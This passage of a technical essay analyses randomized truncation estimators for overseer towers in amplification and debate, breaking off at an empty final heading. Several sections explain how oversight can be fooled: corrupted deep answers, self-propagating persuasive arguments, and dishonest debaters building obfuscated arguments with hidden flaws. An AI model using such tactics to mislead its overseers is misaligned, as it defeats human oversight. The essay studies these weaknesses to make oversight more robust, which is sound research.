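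The result requires γL < 1, so γ < 1 is not always enough. Here L is a bound on how much the sampled rule can magnify differences between its inputs. For the simplest estimator, L is exp(R/τ), where R is the range of possible costs and τ controls the smoothing. If R equals τ, γ must be below 0.37. In the experiments, the version with unbiased soft minimums could become numerically unstable as the depth increased, while the biased version remained stable even with few samples.

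## Can the estimate be kept within the range of a valid verdict?

A verdict is a yes or no, or a probability between 0 and 1, but Russian roulette can return values outside that range. In the running example with s = 0.5, it returns 1.3 in one run out of eight and 1.7 in one out of sixteen. These values are harmless if the engineer only averages many runs, and some training losses can use them as targets. They are a problem when a decision, such as whether to release a program, depends on a single run. No method can repair out-of-range estimates in general. But if overseers can tell when the verdict from the level below would make no difference to them, a run can return yes or no with exactly the right probability.

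### Deeper runs and clipped outputs

The engineer could keep the estimates in range by raising s. In the running example the nth correction is 0.4 × 0.5^n and its weight is 1/s^n, so for s above 0.5 the estimate always stays below

0.5 + 0.4/(2s − 1).

This bound is at most 1 only if s is at least 0.9. At s = 0.9, the average run goes 9 levels deep, and a fixed tower of that depth would be within 0.001 of the limit. The engineer also can't choose s safely without roughly knowing the limit verdict. If c and the base answer are still 0.5 but the limit is a different number above 0.5, s has to be at least as large as the limit. A program with a limit verdict of 0.99 would need runs that average at least 99 levels.

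The single-term estimator stays in range only at s = 0.5, where it returns 0.8 or 1. A larger s scales the base answer above 1, and a smaller s makes the weighted corrections grow without bound.

The engineer could instead clip the output, reporting 1 whenever the estimate is higher. With s = 0.5, half of the runs return 0.5, a quarter return 0.9, and the remaining quarter now return 1, so the average falls from 0.9 to 0.725. For a bad program the error goes the other way. With the serious bug from the earlier example, which lowers the limit to 0.2, the estimate is 0.5 − 0.3N, which is negative a quarter of the time, and replacing negative values with 0 raises the average to 0.3. Clipping has cut the difference between the good program and the bad one from 0.7 to 0.425. (If the estimates set penalties, clipping would also weaken them as a deterrent.)

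Clipping the average of many runs is much better than clipping each run. An average of 100 runs exceeds 1 only occasionally, and clipping it introduces a bias of about 0.001. It also helps to include the first three levels in every run and start the coin tosses after them. Only one run in 16 then exceeds 1, and clipping each run lowers the average only to 0.894. These runs have an average depth of 4, and a fixed tower of depth 4 gives 0.875, so this is a reasonable compromise for someone who can accept a small bias.

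### Why there is no general repair

Łatuszyński, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2009) point out in *Simulating Events of Unknown Probabilities via Reverse Time Martingales* that producing an unbiased estimate between 0 and 1 is equivalent to producing a yes-or-no verdict whose probability of yes is exactly the quantity being estimated. Given an estimate of 0.7, the engineer can draw a random number uniformly between 0 and 1 and approve if it is at most 0.7. Conversely, such a verdict, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, is already an estimate in the valid range.

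*On nonnegative unbiased estimators* (Jacob and Thiery, 2013) proves that no algorithm can turn unbiased estimates without known bounds into unbiased estimates that are never negative. This is true even if the user knows that the quantity being estimated is, say, larger than 1.

Their argument relies on rare, extreme values. Suppose one source of estimates always returns 0.9. A second source does too, except that one time in a million it returns about −800,000, which lowers its average to 0.1. An algorithm that reads 1,000 estimates cannot distinguish the two sources in 99.9% of runs. In those runs its output must average 0.9, because that is the right answer for the first source. To average 0.1 on the second source, it must produce large negative outputs in the remaining 0.1%.

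A rare, huge positive value causes the same problem at the top of the range. In the running example, Russian roulette never returns less than 0.5, but this lower bound does not guarantee that the output stays at or below 1.

Known bounds on both sides do help. Suppose the estimates always lie between a and b, and the engineer wants a non-negative estimate of f(x), where x is their unknown average and f is continuous and not zero everywhere. Jacob and Thiery show that a method exists exactly when

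f(x) ≥ ε × min((x − a)^n, (b − x)^n)

for some ε > 0, some whole number n, and every x between a and b. So f may fall to zero at the ends of the interval, though not too quickly, and it can't touch zero in between. They also note an exception for approximations that never decrease. All the corrections are then positive or zero, so Russian roulette can't give a negative result, although it can still exceed 1.

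Bounds also help an overseer who must divide by a probability she can only estimate. *Unbiased Estimation of the Reciprocal Mean for Non-negative Random Variables* (Moka, Kroese and Juneja, 2019) studies a single-term estimator of 1/E[Z] that multiplies factors of the form 1 − wZ, each with a fresh sample of Z. If Z never exceeds b, any w below 1/b keeps every factor positive. Russian roulette can give negative values for the same problem even when Z is bounded.

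The bias from clipping can sometimes be removed exactly. Paes Leme and Niazadeh (2026), in *Combinatorial Bernoulli Factories with Polynomially Many Coins*, do this for outputs such as a complete pairing of two groups, where each pair must occur with a probability that the algorithm can estimate only from coin flips. The algorithm averages a batch of flips. If the average falls outside the valid region, the algorithm substitutes a known safe point and records the difference. With a small probability, it replaces its main output with a correction designed to cancel the recorded differences on average. The correction must also be valid, which is possible because the differences are rare and have a known maximum size. This method does not work if the overshoot has no maximum, which may be true of a Russian roulette estimate.

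### The sign problem

Lyne and colleagues got negative estimates when they used Russian roulette for Bayesian inference. Their algorithm moves among possible values of a model's parameters, and it accepts a move with a probability that depends on the ratio of the new and old likelihood estimates. If one of the estimates is negative, the ratio is negative too and can't give a valid probability. In a test on a 10 × 10 grid of interacting magnetic spins, about 5% of the Russian roulette estimates were negative. Physicists call the difficulty caused by negative values the *sign problem*. In its most general form it is NP-hard, so an efficient solution probably doesn't exist.

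Lyne and colleagues adopted a partial solution from physics. The algorithm uses the absolute value of each estimate to decide on moves, but it records the sign. At the end, it computes

(sum of sign × result)/(sum of signs),

where each result is the quantity of interest at one step. In the spin test this gave 0.2004 for a parameter's average, compared with 0.2008 from a long run with exact likelihoods.

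The repair works poorly when many signs are negative, because positive and negative terms nearly cancel and the variance becomes high. The average sign falls from 0.9 when 5% are negative to 0.1 when 45% are, and the algorithm then needs very roughly 80 times as many samples for the same precision. Wei and Murray (2017), in *Markov Chain Truncation for Doubly-Intractable Inference*, make negative estimates rarer by letting successive approximations share their random choices, so that the approximations often become identical and later corrections are zero. They prove that if the method runs for T steps before truncation begins, the estimate is non-negative with probability at least 1 − 2/(T + 1). Neither approach would help an engineer who has only one program and an estimate of −0.4 for it.

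### Bernoulli factories

A *Bernoulli factory* flips a coin of unknown bias p as many times as necessary and outputs one flip of a coin with bias f(p), where f is a chosen function. John von Neumann's early example makes a fair coin out of a biased one by flipping it twice, starting again if the two flips match, and otherwise reporting the first. In a tower, the coin is an overseer who approves with unknown probability p, and taking the majority of three verdicts is a factory for 3p² − 2p³. *Multiparameter Bernoulli Factories* (Paes Leme and Schneider, 2022) considers coins with several different unknown biases, which would correspond to an overseer with several different reviewers below her.

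Michael Keane and George O'Brien worked out in 1994 which functions have a factory. As *Exact sampling for intractable probability distributions via a Bernoulli factory* (2010) states the condition, f must either be constant, or be continuous and satisfy

min(f(p), 1 − f(p)) ≥ min(p, 1 − p)^n

for some n and every possible p. This rules out a rule that approves whenever p is above 0.5, if p can be on either side of 0.5, because such a rule is not continuous.

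Doubling is also impossible if p can be anywhere between 0 and 1/2. When p is 1/4, the factory must return "no" half the time, so some finite sequences of flips must lead to "no". Łatuszyński and colleagues show that the probability of these sequences stays above some fixed positive number as p approaches 1/2. But doubling requires the probability of "no" to approach zero.

Randomized truncation also multiplies by constants larger than 1, so it runs into the same obstacle. To multiply p by C, the engineer has to know some margin ε such that Cp is at most 1 − ε. *Nearly optimal Bernoulli factories for linear functions* (Huber, 2013) gives a method that needs at most 9.5 × C/ε flips on average, and proves that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

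An exact verdict can take hundreds of overseer calls. Suppose the engineer uses Russian roulette with s = 0.6, which in the running example gives estimates between 0.5 and 2.5, and she knows that the limit verdict is at most 0.95. She subtracts 0.5 from each estimate and halves the result to get a number between 0 and 1, which she can turn into a coin flip. This coin has bias p = 0.2, and she wants one with bias 0.5 + 2p = 0.9. So she tosses a fair coin, approves if it lands heads, and otherwise uses Huber's method to flip a coin with bias 4p. With C = 4 and ε = 0.1, the bound for Huber's method is 380 flips, but she only needs it half of the time, so the bound is 190 flips on average. Each flip takes a Russian roulette run of 2.5 overseer calls on average, so one exact verdict could take 475 calls on average.

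Randomized truncation can also keep the estimate in range by itself if the approximations have the right form. *A debiased Bernoulli factory and unbiased estimation of a probability* (Koskela, Latuszyński and colleagues, 2025) builds them from the coefficients of a particular Bernoulli factory and proves that the truncated estimate of f(p) then stays between 0 and 1. This requires f to be smooth (with somewhat more than three derivatives) and to lie strictly between 0 and 1. The number of flips does not depend on their outcomes, so an overseer could decide how many verdicts to request before seeing any. But the result covers only one overseer's rule, not an infinite tower of overseers.

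### Descending only when the lower verdict matters

In the running example, another method takes much less computation. Each overseer copies the level below half the time, so the top verdict comes from the highest overseer who decides independently. The engineer can therefore start at the top, go down a level only if the current overseer is going to copy, and report the first independent decision.

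Each run returns a yes or no, and these results average exactly 0.9. A run descends one level on average, so it uses two overseers on average, and it never needs weights or a base answer. Unweighted random stopping is biased because it substitutes a guess for lower verdicts that would have affected the outcome. Here a run stops only when no lower verdict could change the outcome.

The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Russian roulette with s = 0.5 uses the same average number of overseers, but its variance is 0.32 even when each overseer reports an exact probability, and infinite when overseers give yes-or-no verdicts.

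This applies *coupling from the past*, which James Propp and David Wilson published in 1996. Their method draws an exact sample from the long-run distribution of a random process, such as repeated shuffling, by treating the process as if it had been running forever. It examines the random choices made in the last step, then those in the last two steps, and so on, until they determine the present state regardless of the starting state. In a tower, the top verdict corresponds to the present state, and each lower level is one step further back.

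The engineer needs to know how an overseer would respond to each possible verdict from below, with the overseer's random choices held fixed, but she doesn't need to know the rates 0.95 and 0.45. If the overseer is a language model that receives only "approve" or "reject", she could run it once on each input with the same random seed. If the two outputs agree, she stops, and if they differ, she goes down a level. This takes four calls on average instead of two. Separate seeds would also give the right average, provided she keeps both outputs and uses the one the overseer gave for the verdict that comes from below. But the outputs would differ more often, raising the average number of descents from 1 to 1.2.

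If the level below sends a detailed report instead, nobody can try every possible report. The engineer would have to trust the overseer to say whether any report could change her mind, and she may be overconfident. Suppose she wrongly thinks she has seen enough, and rejects, in a fifth of the cases where she would have copied the level below. Overseers then decide alone 60% of the time but still approve alone 45% of the time, so the average falls from 0.9 to 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. The engineer could define the tower so that overseers ask for help only when they feel unsure. That would make the method exact by definition, but the tower may have a worse limit verdict.

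If the overseers report exact probabilities, the engineer can use another version. Łatuszyński and colleagues describe a method that works for any probability with known upper and lower bounds that converge to it. In the running example, towers with base answers of 0 and 1 provide these bounds, because a higher verdict at one level always raises the verdict at the level above. Each added level halves the gap between the bounds. The engineer draws one random number between 0 and 1 at the start. She approves if it is below the lower bound, rejects if it is above the upper bound, and otherwise adds a level. The probability that she needs more than n levels is 0.5^n, so the average is again two.

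Descending only when necessary can work even with a nonlinear rule. Suppose each overseer decides alone 70% of the time, approving in 90% of those cases, and otherwise follows the majority of three independent overseers below, consulting the third only if the first two disagree. The procedure then uses about 2.8 overseers on average and approves with probability 0.925, exactly the limit of the infinite tower. But if overseers decided alone much less often, the expected number of overseers used could be infinite.

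The method is also slow when overseers rarely decide for themselves. If they copy the level below 95% of the time, the average run needs 19 descents. Lyne and colleagues similarly note that exact sampling by Propp and Wilson's approach becomes prohibitively slow for large spin models. In the tower of increasingly deferential overseers described earlier, where the limit depends on the base answer, half of all runs would never end. Endless runs are inconvenient, but randomized truncation would return a number for the same tower without any sign that it depended on the base answer.

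Abandoning long runs can cause bias. Paes Leme and Niazadeh warn against running two exact methods in parallel and taking whichever finishes first, because a method's running time can be correlated with its output. Suppose the top overseer approves half of the time without consulting anyone, and otherwise copies a second overseer, who always rejects. The correct probability of approval is 0.5. If the engineer starts two independent runs and reports the first to finish, she will report approval 75% of the time.

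## How would randomized truncation work in amplification?

Amplification mostly uses verdicts as training targets, so individual estimates can be noisy or out of range as long as their average is right. The answer the model in training would give is also a natural base answer. With that base, random recursion would only need to estimate the model's error, and the variance of the estimate would shrink as the model improved.

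### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues run four processes in parallel:

1. The human, H, receives a question and asks the model, X, a subquestion. H reads X's answer and asks another. After a fixed number of subquestions, H gives a final answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns to predict what H does at each step.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give the resulting answers in one step.

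At first X answers at random, so H gets only the easiest questions right. X learns to copy those answers, which lets H use X to answer slightly harder questions, and so on. H′ saves a lot of human work. The program that played H answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, whereas learning the same tasks from correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

One task is to say where an item ends up after 32 repetitions of a shuffle. H asks X where the item is after 16 repetitions, then where an item in that position goes after 16 more. Full recursion would keep halving until it reached 32 single lookups. Amplification instead uses X's 16-step answers directly, because X learned to give them earlier in training, from questions that H split into 8-step ones. The regress is therefore spread over training, with each round doing one step of decomposition and building on the rounds before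 it.

This saves a great deal of computation, but each distillation can add an error. Christiano and colleagues found that X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. At each depth, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than X was one level down, because it needed several correct answers from X.

In the running example, H's answer is 0.45 plus half of X's, so perfect distillation would halve X's error in each round. If every distillation comes out 0.02 too low, the error settles at 0.02/(1 − c) = 0.04, since c = 0.5 here. With c = 0.95, it would settle at 0.4. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that this kind of training leads to HCH only in the limit of a perfect predictor, with infinite data, model size and training time.

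### What researchers have done with it since

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) was the most ambitious early test, and it used novels. A model summarized each passage of a book and then summarized the summaries, up to three levels above the passages. People could judge each step without reading the book. Over 5% of the best model's whole-book summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average they were much worse than human ones. The model's whole-book summaries also scored lower than the individual steps, because errors from each level carried upward.

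A model trained on the whole tree did about as well as one trained only on the opening passages and their combined summary. Wu and colleagues chose a random depth in one phase of training, but only to pick which summary to train on. They never distilled the tree into a single call, which would have required a model that could read an entire book.

Some newer systems keep the tree at run time. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a model that handles long inputs by calling models on parts of them. It trained a small version on transcripts from a much larger model. The lowest calls are ordinary model requests, and the levels above have to rely on their answers. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) trains recursion with fake sub-calls whose answers come from a program. This keeps a weak model's mistakes out of the training data, but it requires a program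 that can produce the answers. For harder tasks, decomposition may be the bottleneck. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that human decomposition is hard to scale and proposes training a model to decompose tasks instead.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) treats the Go program AlphaGo Zero as an earlier success of the same loop. Search improved on the network's choice of moves, and the network then learned from the search. The program played 4.9 million games with a distillation every 25,000, or about 196 rounds (the essay gives 1,960, apparently an arithmetic error). But the rules of Go determine who won, so the network had an outside check on its errors, while amplification is meant for tasks without one.

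### Three ways to answer a subquestion

Let M be X's current answer to a question, and let e be the limit verdict minus M. The engineer could produce a training target in three ways.

The first is to *always trust the model one level down*, as Christiano and colleagues do. H answers using M, so the target is 0.45 + 0.5 × M and the target's error is c × e.

The second is to *recurse at random and report the result unweighted*. A coin flip determines whether to accept M's answer or have H answer, and each subquestion gets its own flip. In an online discussion of a related training method, Hubinger suggested something close to this, recursing on subquestions "some percentage of the time", perhaps depending on how useful the recursion would be, but he did not suggest reweighting.

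The third is to *recurse at random and reweight*. Nobody appears to have published or tested this design, which follows from applying the Russian roulette estimator with M as the base answer. With probability 1 − s, the engineer reports M. Otherwise she obtains a subanswer by the same procedure, H uses it to give an answer A, and she reports

Z = M + (A − M)/s.

Dividing by s cancels the chance of recursing, so E[Z] = E[A]. As with branch-by-branch stopping, this gives E[Z] = 0.45 + 0.5 × E[Z], so Z averages 0.9 whatever M is. The variance formula for Russian roulette applies with e as the initial distance:

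Var(Z) = e² × (1 − s)/(s − c²).

With c = s = 0.5, the variance is 2e². If M is the old base answer of 0.5, then e = 0.4 and the variance is 0.32, as before. If M is within 0.1 of the limit, the variance is at most 0.02. Each further level of recursion now adds e to the estimate, so with M = 0.8 the results are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and so on.

X may be better at some levels than others. If e_0 is its error on the top question, e_1 its error on the subquestion, and so on, the variance with c = s = 0.5 is

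e_0² + e_1²/2 + e_2²/4 + …

Mistakes on deep subquestions therefore matter less, though a very large one could still dominate.

The derivation assumes that H combines answers linearly. If H combines them nonlinearly, the engineer would instead run whole towers with X at the bottom and reweight their corrections, under the conditions given earlier. She could also recurse more often on some questions than others, as long as she adjusted the weights to match.

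With s = 0.5, all three designs use one answer from H per target on average. In this table, the last column gives X's eventual error if every distillation lands 0.02 too low:

| Design | Average target, M = 0.5 | Average target, M = 0.8 | Variance, M = 0.5 | Eventual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust X | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Random, unweighted | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Random, reweighted | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

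If distillation is perfect, random recursion converges to the limit verdict even without reweighting. The unweighted target has two thirds of X's error, so repeated rounds shrink the error toward zero. Once X gives the limit verdict at every level, H's answer agrees with X's, so where a run stops doesn't matter. In his overview, Hubinger makes a similar point about letting the model play H some fixed fraction of the time, which he says is "effectively the same" procedure.

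Reweighting helps because distillation is imperfect. On average, the reweighted target does not depend on X's past errors, so they do not accumulate. The advantage grows when the tower settles slowly. With c = 0.95, always trusting X leads to an error of 0.4, while the error with reweighting is still 0.02. However, s must then exceed 0.9025, and a run with s = 0.95 takes 19 answers from H on average.

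None of the designs can provide a conclusion that the tower lacks. For example, if HCH has several solutions, X's starting point may determine which one results.

### Where trusting the model works better

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* describes a strategy in which H carries out one step of a computation and asks X what happens from there. A run that stops before the end of the computation only returns X's guess. If the computation has 20 steps and s = 0.5, about one run in a million reaches the end, and its correction has a weight of about a million, so the reweighted average is correct but useless in practice. If the engineer instead always trusts X one level down, X can learn the last step first, then the one before it, and finish in about 20 rounds.

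A commenter on the same post points out that the fixed point can solve problems that no physical machine is likely to solve efficiently. Arguments that HCH is safe may therefore not apply to the trained model. Unbiased targets would not fix this, because X still has to learn to match them.

A mixture of the two approaches may be the most practical option, and computer graphics has a working example. *Real-time Neural Radiance Caching for Path Tracing* (Müller, Rousselle and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to predict how much light leaves each point in a scene. The light leaving one point depends on the light arriving from other points, and so on without end. Most training paths stop after a few bounces and use the network's prediction for the rest. Each round of training therefore adds bounces to what the network predicts, much as each round of amplification adds a level.

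This gives less noisy targets, but the network may be wrong where a path ends, and the targets omit light from sources that training paths never reach. So Müller and colleagues let every sixteenth training path end only by Russian roulette, which adds little computation. On average, the whole system produced images 13.6 times as fast as the baseline at equal error, though this doesn't show how much the roulette paths contributed.

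If the engineer similarly used reweighted targets for one question in sixteen and trusted X for the rest, the eventual error in the running example would fall only from 0.04 to 0.038. With c = 0.95, it would fall from 0.4 to 0.18, and H would give about two answers per question instead of one. A few unbiased targets help most when errors would otherwise persist through many rounds.

### Which training losses preserve the average

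With squared error, the gradient for a prediction p and target Z is 2(p − Z). This is linear in Z, so replacing an exact target with a noisy one with the same average leaves the average gradient unchanged. *Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) used this fact to train networks to remove noise from photographs without clean examples. On one standard type of noise, networks trained on noisy targets scored 31.61 decibels, and those trained on clean targets scored 31.63 (higher is better).

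They also found that, for a fixed number of exposures, many scenes with two noisy shots each worked better than a few scenes with a nearly clean target. By analogy, the engineer should probably use extra runs on new programs instead of averaging repeated runs on the same one. In the running example, the squared error from trusting X is e²/4 and the variance of a reweighted target is 2e². So for any e, reweighting gives a more accurate average once X can pool more than eight similar questions.

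Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities, is also linear in the target. But a single target of 1.3 pushes the prediction toward 1 without limit, and only the other examples pull it back. A large model that memorizes individual targets could therefore behave badly. Christiano and colleagues trained on each question and answer about ten times, so drawing a new random target each time would be safer.

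Other losses change what X learns:

- **Absolute error** leads to the median instead of the mean. The two agree for symmetric distributions, as *Noise2Noise Revisited* (2026) notes, but random-depth estimates are lopsided. If s is below 0.5, more than half of runs return M, so the best prediction is M and X learns nothing.
- **Relative squared error** divides by the square of the prediction. Tinits and Mann (2025), in *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training*, show that this adds roughly the variance divided by the mean. With M = 0.5, X would learn about 1.26 instead of 0.9. Müller and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the divisor as a constant when they compute the gradient.
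- **Compressing large values** reduces the influence of outliers but usually causes bias. If the engineer took square roots of both predictions and targets, X would learn 0.83. That is better than the 0.725 from clipping each target at 1, and Tinits and Mann find some combinations of compression and loss that add very little bias.

Reinforcement learning preserves the average if the update is proportional to the reward. It loses this property if the engineer clips rewards, approves only those above a threshold, or compares two estimates and records which is higher. Picking the answer with the highest estimate is especially risky. Suppose ten programs all have a limit verdict of 0.9 and M is 0.5 for each. The highest of their ten estimates averages about 2.0, and it belongs to whichever program happened to get the deepest run. Training X on the estimates first and then comparing its predictions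 would be better, because the predictions average out much of the noise.

### Shared errors and corrupted answers

The main objection to this design is that truncation may not be the most serious source of error. Suppose H approves two percentage points too often at every level, so that H's answer is 0.47 + 0.5x. The limit verdict is then 0.94, which reweighting recovers exactly, and more runs only make the engineer more confident in the wrong number. Such errors are likely when the overseers are copies of the same person or model.

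Errors in H′ have the same effect, but the engineer can correct those. She could use H′ for every answer, also ask the real H in one case in twenty, chosen at random, and in those cases add twenty times the difference between their answers. This is randomized truncation with a single correction. Each answer would equal H's on average, but the correction would not reveal any mistake that H and H′ share.

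An isolated mistake is different. Suppose a single answer from H, n levels down, is too high by an amount a. In an ordinary tower this raises the top verdict by a × c^(n−1). In a reweighted run it raises the estimate by

(a/s) × (c/s)^(n−1).

With c = 0.5, a mistake five levels down would normally raise the verdict by a/16. In a reweighted run, the same mistake raises the estimate by 2a if s = 0.5, and by about 26a if s = 0.3, even though the variance without mistakes is finite. With s = 0.3, about two runs in a thousand go that deep, so an attacker who could recognize and corrupt just those runs would shift the average of a thousand runs by about 0.05a. Keeping s at or above c prevents the effect from growing with depth.

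Accidental mistakes are less of a problem for the average, because the weights only make up for how rarely runs go deep. If each answer has an independent probability p of being too high by a, the average rises by pa/(1 − c), the same as in the infinite tower.

Persuasive arguments are more dangerous because they can spread. An argument that convinces one copy of H to endorse it and pass it on will probably convince the copy above too, and asking ten copies instead of one does not help. Suppose each level has a 1% chance of introducing such an argument, and every level above repeats it. A tower of depth 3 avoids this 97% of the time, but an infinite tower never does. The limit verdict is then the one the argument supports, and an unbiased estimate of it is worse than the biased answer from a shallow tower.

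Christiano hopes to prevent this by splitting questions into pieces too simple to contain a harmful argument. That would sacrifice some abilities. A translator, for example, would never see a whole sentence. Hubinger proposes that a human regularly inspect the model for deception, using tools that reveal its internal workings and help from an earlier version of the model. Either measure could reduce corruption in the tower itself, which changing the stopping probability cannot do.

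## How would randomized truncation work in debate?

Randomized truncation suits debate less well than amplification. A debate follows only one path through the tree of subclaims, so extra depth adds little computation and truncation saves less. An opponent chooses that path, so the quantity to estimate is the outcome of a game, not an average over branches. In prover–estimator debate, a recursive protocol designed to cope with hidden flaws, the decisive human check comes in the last round, which random stopping would usually skip.

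### One path through the tree

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, give a small example of recursive debate. A dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20 (there are 8), and that 5 of them are no greater than 10. The honest debater knows that only 4 are, so she objects to the second claim. The dishonest debater then has to defend it, and claims that 2 of the 5 primes lie between 5 and 10. The honest debater objects again, and the judge can now decide the whole debate by checking the few numbers between 5 and 10, of which only 7 is prime.

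The number of steps saved grows quickly with depth. Suppose it takes 100 steps to justify a claim using simpler claims, and there are three levels of claims. Writing out the full argument would take 100³, or a million, steps. A recursive debate, as described in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, takes about 300 because the debaters expand only one claim at each level. With a fourth level, the full argument would take 100 million steps and the debate about 400.

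Debate uses much the same tree as HCH. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the two debaters have this tree "in their heads" and take one path down it until they reach something a human can check. But debate evaluates the tree differently. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) analyzes a two-step version in which the answer is yes if the first debater has a statement that convinces the judge whatever the second debater replies. Longer debates alternate between "there is a statement" and "for every reply", and the result is the value of the game under best play.

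This value can be far from an average. If an argument needs all of its 1,024 basic claims and one is false, 99.9% of the claims are true, but a capable opponent challenges the false one and wins. The random-walk method for averaging overseers can't estimate this value because it picks branches with known probabilities and divides by them, and an opponent's choice has no known probability. Averaging more debates doesn't help either if the opponent misses the flaw every time.

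The engineer could still randomize the depth. The depth-n verdict would be the outcome of a debate with n statements, and it may take a while to settle as n grows. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater recommends a vacation in Alaska and the other Bali. The first says that a passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might change her mind after every statement. Irving and colleagues suggest asking her opinion at several points to see whether it is converging.

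If it is, the engineer could apply the Russian roulette estimator to the successive opinions. A debate has a branching factor of 1, so the variance and the compute required can both be finite for any contraction factor below 1. But for the same reason, she usually has enough compute to run a long debate to the end.

### Arguments that hide their flaws

All this assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that neither side could find. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

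The standard illustration uses a number x that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that x is not prime, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into four intervals, and claims that each interval contains no factor of x. Exactly one of these four claims is false. To win, the honest debater has to pick the right interval, then the right part of that interval, and so on. This amounts to factoring x, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

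Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, because she could learn that testing for primality is much easier than factoring. But they constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, the second claim is false; otherwise the first is. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. An honest debater who can't tell which of the chosen statements are true will find the false one about once in 1,024 debates.

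In that case the opponent does no better than chance. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if random recursion would find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. Random stopping would make this worse, because many debates would end before reaching the false claim.

### Writing out the whole argument

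One way to avoid the problem is to give up recursion. In the simplest protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater writes out every step of the argument, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest critic can check every step, so it can find any flaw. The method is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount of work. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows as T × log T, while the number of human judgments stays constant.

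The protocol has no levels, so randomized truncation has nothing to cut. The drawback is that somebody has to write out an argument a human could check in full, which in the three-level example means a million steps instead of 300. (*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops doubly efficient protocols with a single AI system in place of the two debaters.)

When human judgments vary, the first debater states a probability for each one, such as a 75% chance that a rater would find a serious flaw in a certain study. If the critic disputes a probability, the judge asks many raters and compares their answers with it. The number of judgments is then proportional to K², where K limits how much a small change in the probabilities can change the final result. This number still doesn't depend directly on T, but the constants in the published protocol are so large that even with K = 1, the judge would collect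 about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. A practical version would presumably use far fewer.

### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the recursion but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and defends her answer. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true.

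Bob starts by giving a probability that the answer is yes. The referee draws a yes or no with that probability, and Alice gets a small reward, r^(d+1), if it matches her answer. The rounds then count down from d to 0. In each round k above 0:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims. A rule fixed before the debate, which she can't change, determines the answer to the claim from the answers to the subclaims.
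3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution for the answers to the subclaims.
4. The referee draws a set of answers from this distribution, applies the rule, and subtracts Bob's earlier probability from the result (1 for true, 0 for false). Alice receives r^k times this difference if she said "too low", minus that amount if she said "too high", and nothing if she said "about right".
5. Alice picks one subclaim to be the next claim, and Bob's probability for it carries over.

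In round 0, a human judges the current claim, and the referee compares the judgment with Bob's probability. The reward from this comparison has weight r^0 = 1. The ratio r is 1/ρ, where ρ measures the argument's fragility, so with ρ = 2 the weights double every round. Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's.

In the factoring example, Bob gives a probability of zero that x is prime. He then gives each of the four intervals a 75% chance of having no factor, with a joint distribution in which exactly one interval has a factor. His answers are consistent because they always imply that x is not prime. Suppose Alice picks an interval at random and says that 75% is too low. If a human could check that interval, she would gain 0.25 three times out of four and lose 0.75 otherwise, for an average of zero. She can gain on average only if she knows something about where the factor is, so Bob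 doesn't need to find it.

### Which arguments are stable?

Bob can be dishonest too. He might reject a true claim and spread his error so thinly over the subclaims that none of his individual probabilities looks bad. The protocol limits this by requiring the argument to be *ρ-stable*. Suppose someone guesses the answers to all the subclaims, with a probability of at most ε of being wrong about each, and the guesses may be correlated. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability of then getting the main claim wrong is at most ρ × ε, for every ε and at every claim the debate might reach.

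An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this by using each subclaim's overall (marginal) probability of error.

For example, suppose Alice gives four true subclaims and any three are enough to establish the main claim, so the main claim fails only if at least two of them do. Bob does the most damage by choosing two at random and calling both false. He is then wrong about each subclaim half the time and wrong about the main claim every time, so ρ = 2. If the main claim needed all four, he could call just one false, chosen at random, and ρ would be 4. In a medical example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim that most studies find this is stable with ρ = 4.

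In reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the earlier version, Barnes objected that stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition allows such an argument, but with ρ as large as the number of subclaims. The protocol then gives only a very weak signal, so her objection still has force. Brown-Cohen and Irving pointed to arguments with plenty of independent evidence, which they had shown to be stable under the earlier definition, but someone would still have to establish that the evidence is independent.

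### What the protocol guarantees

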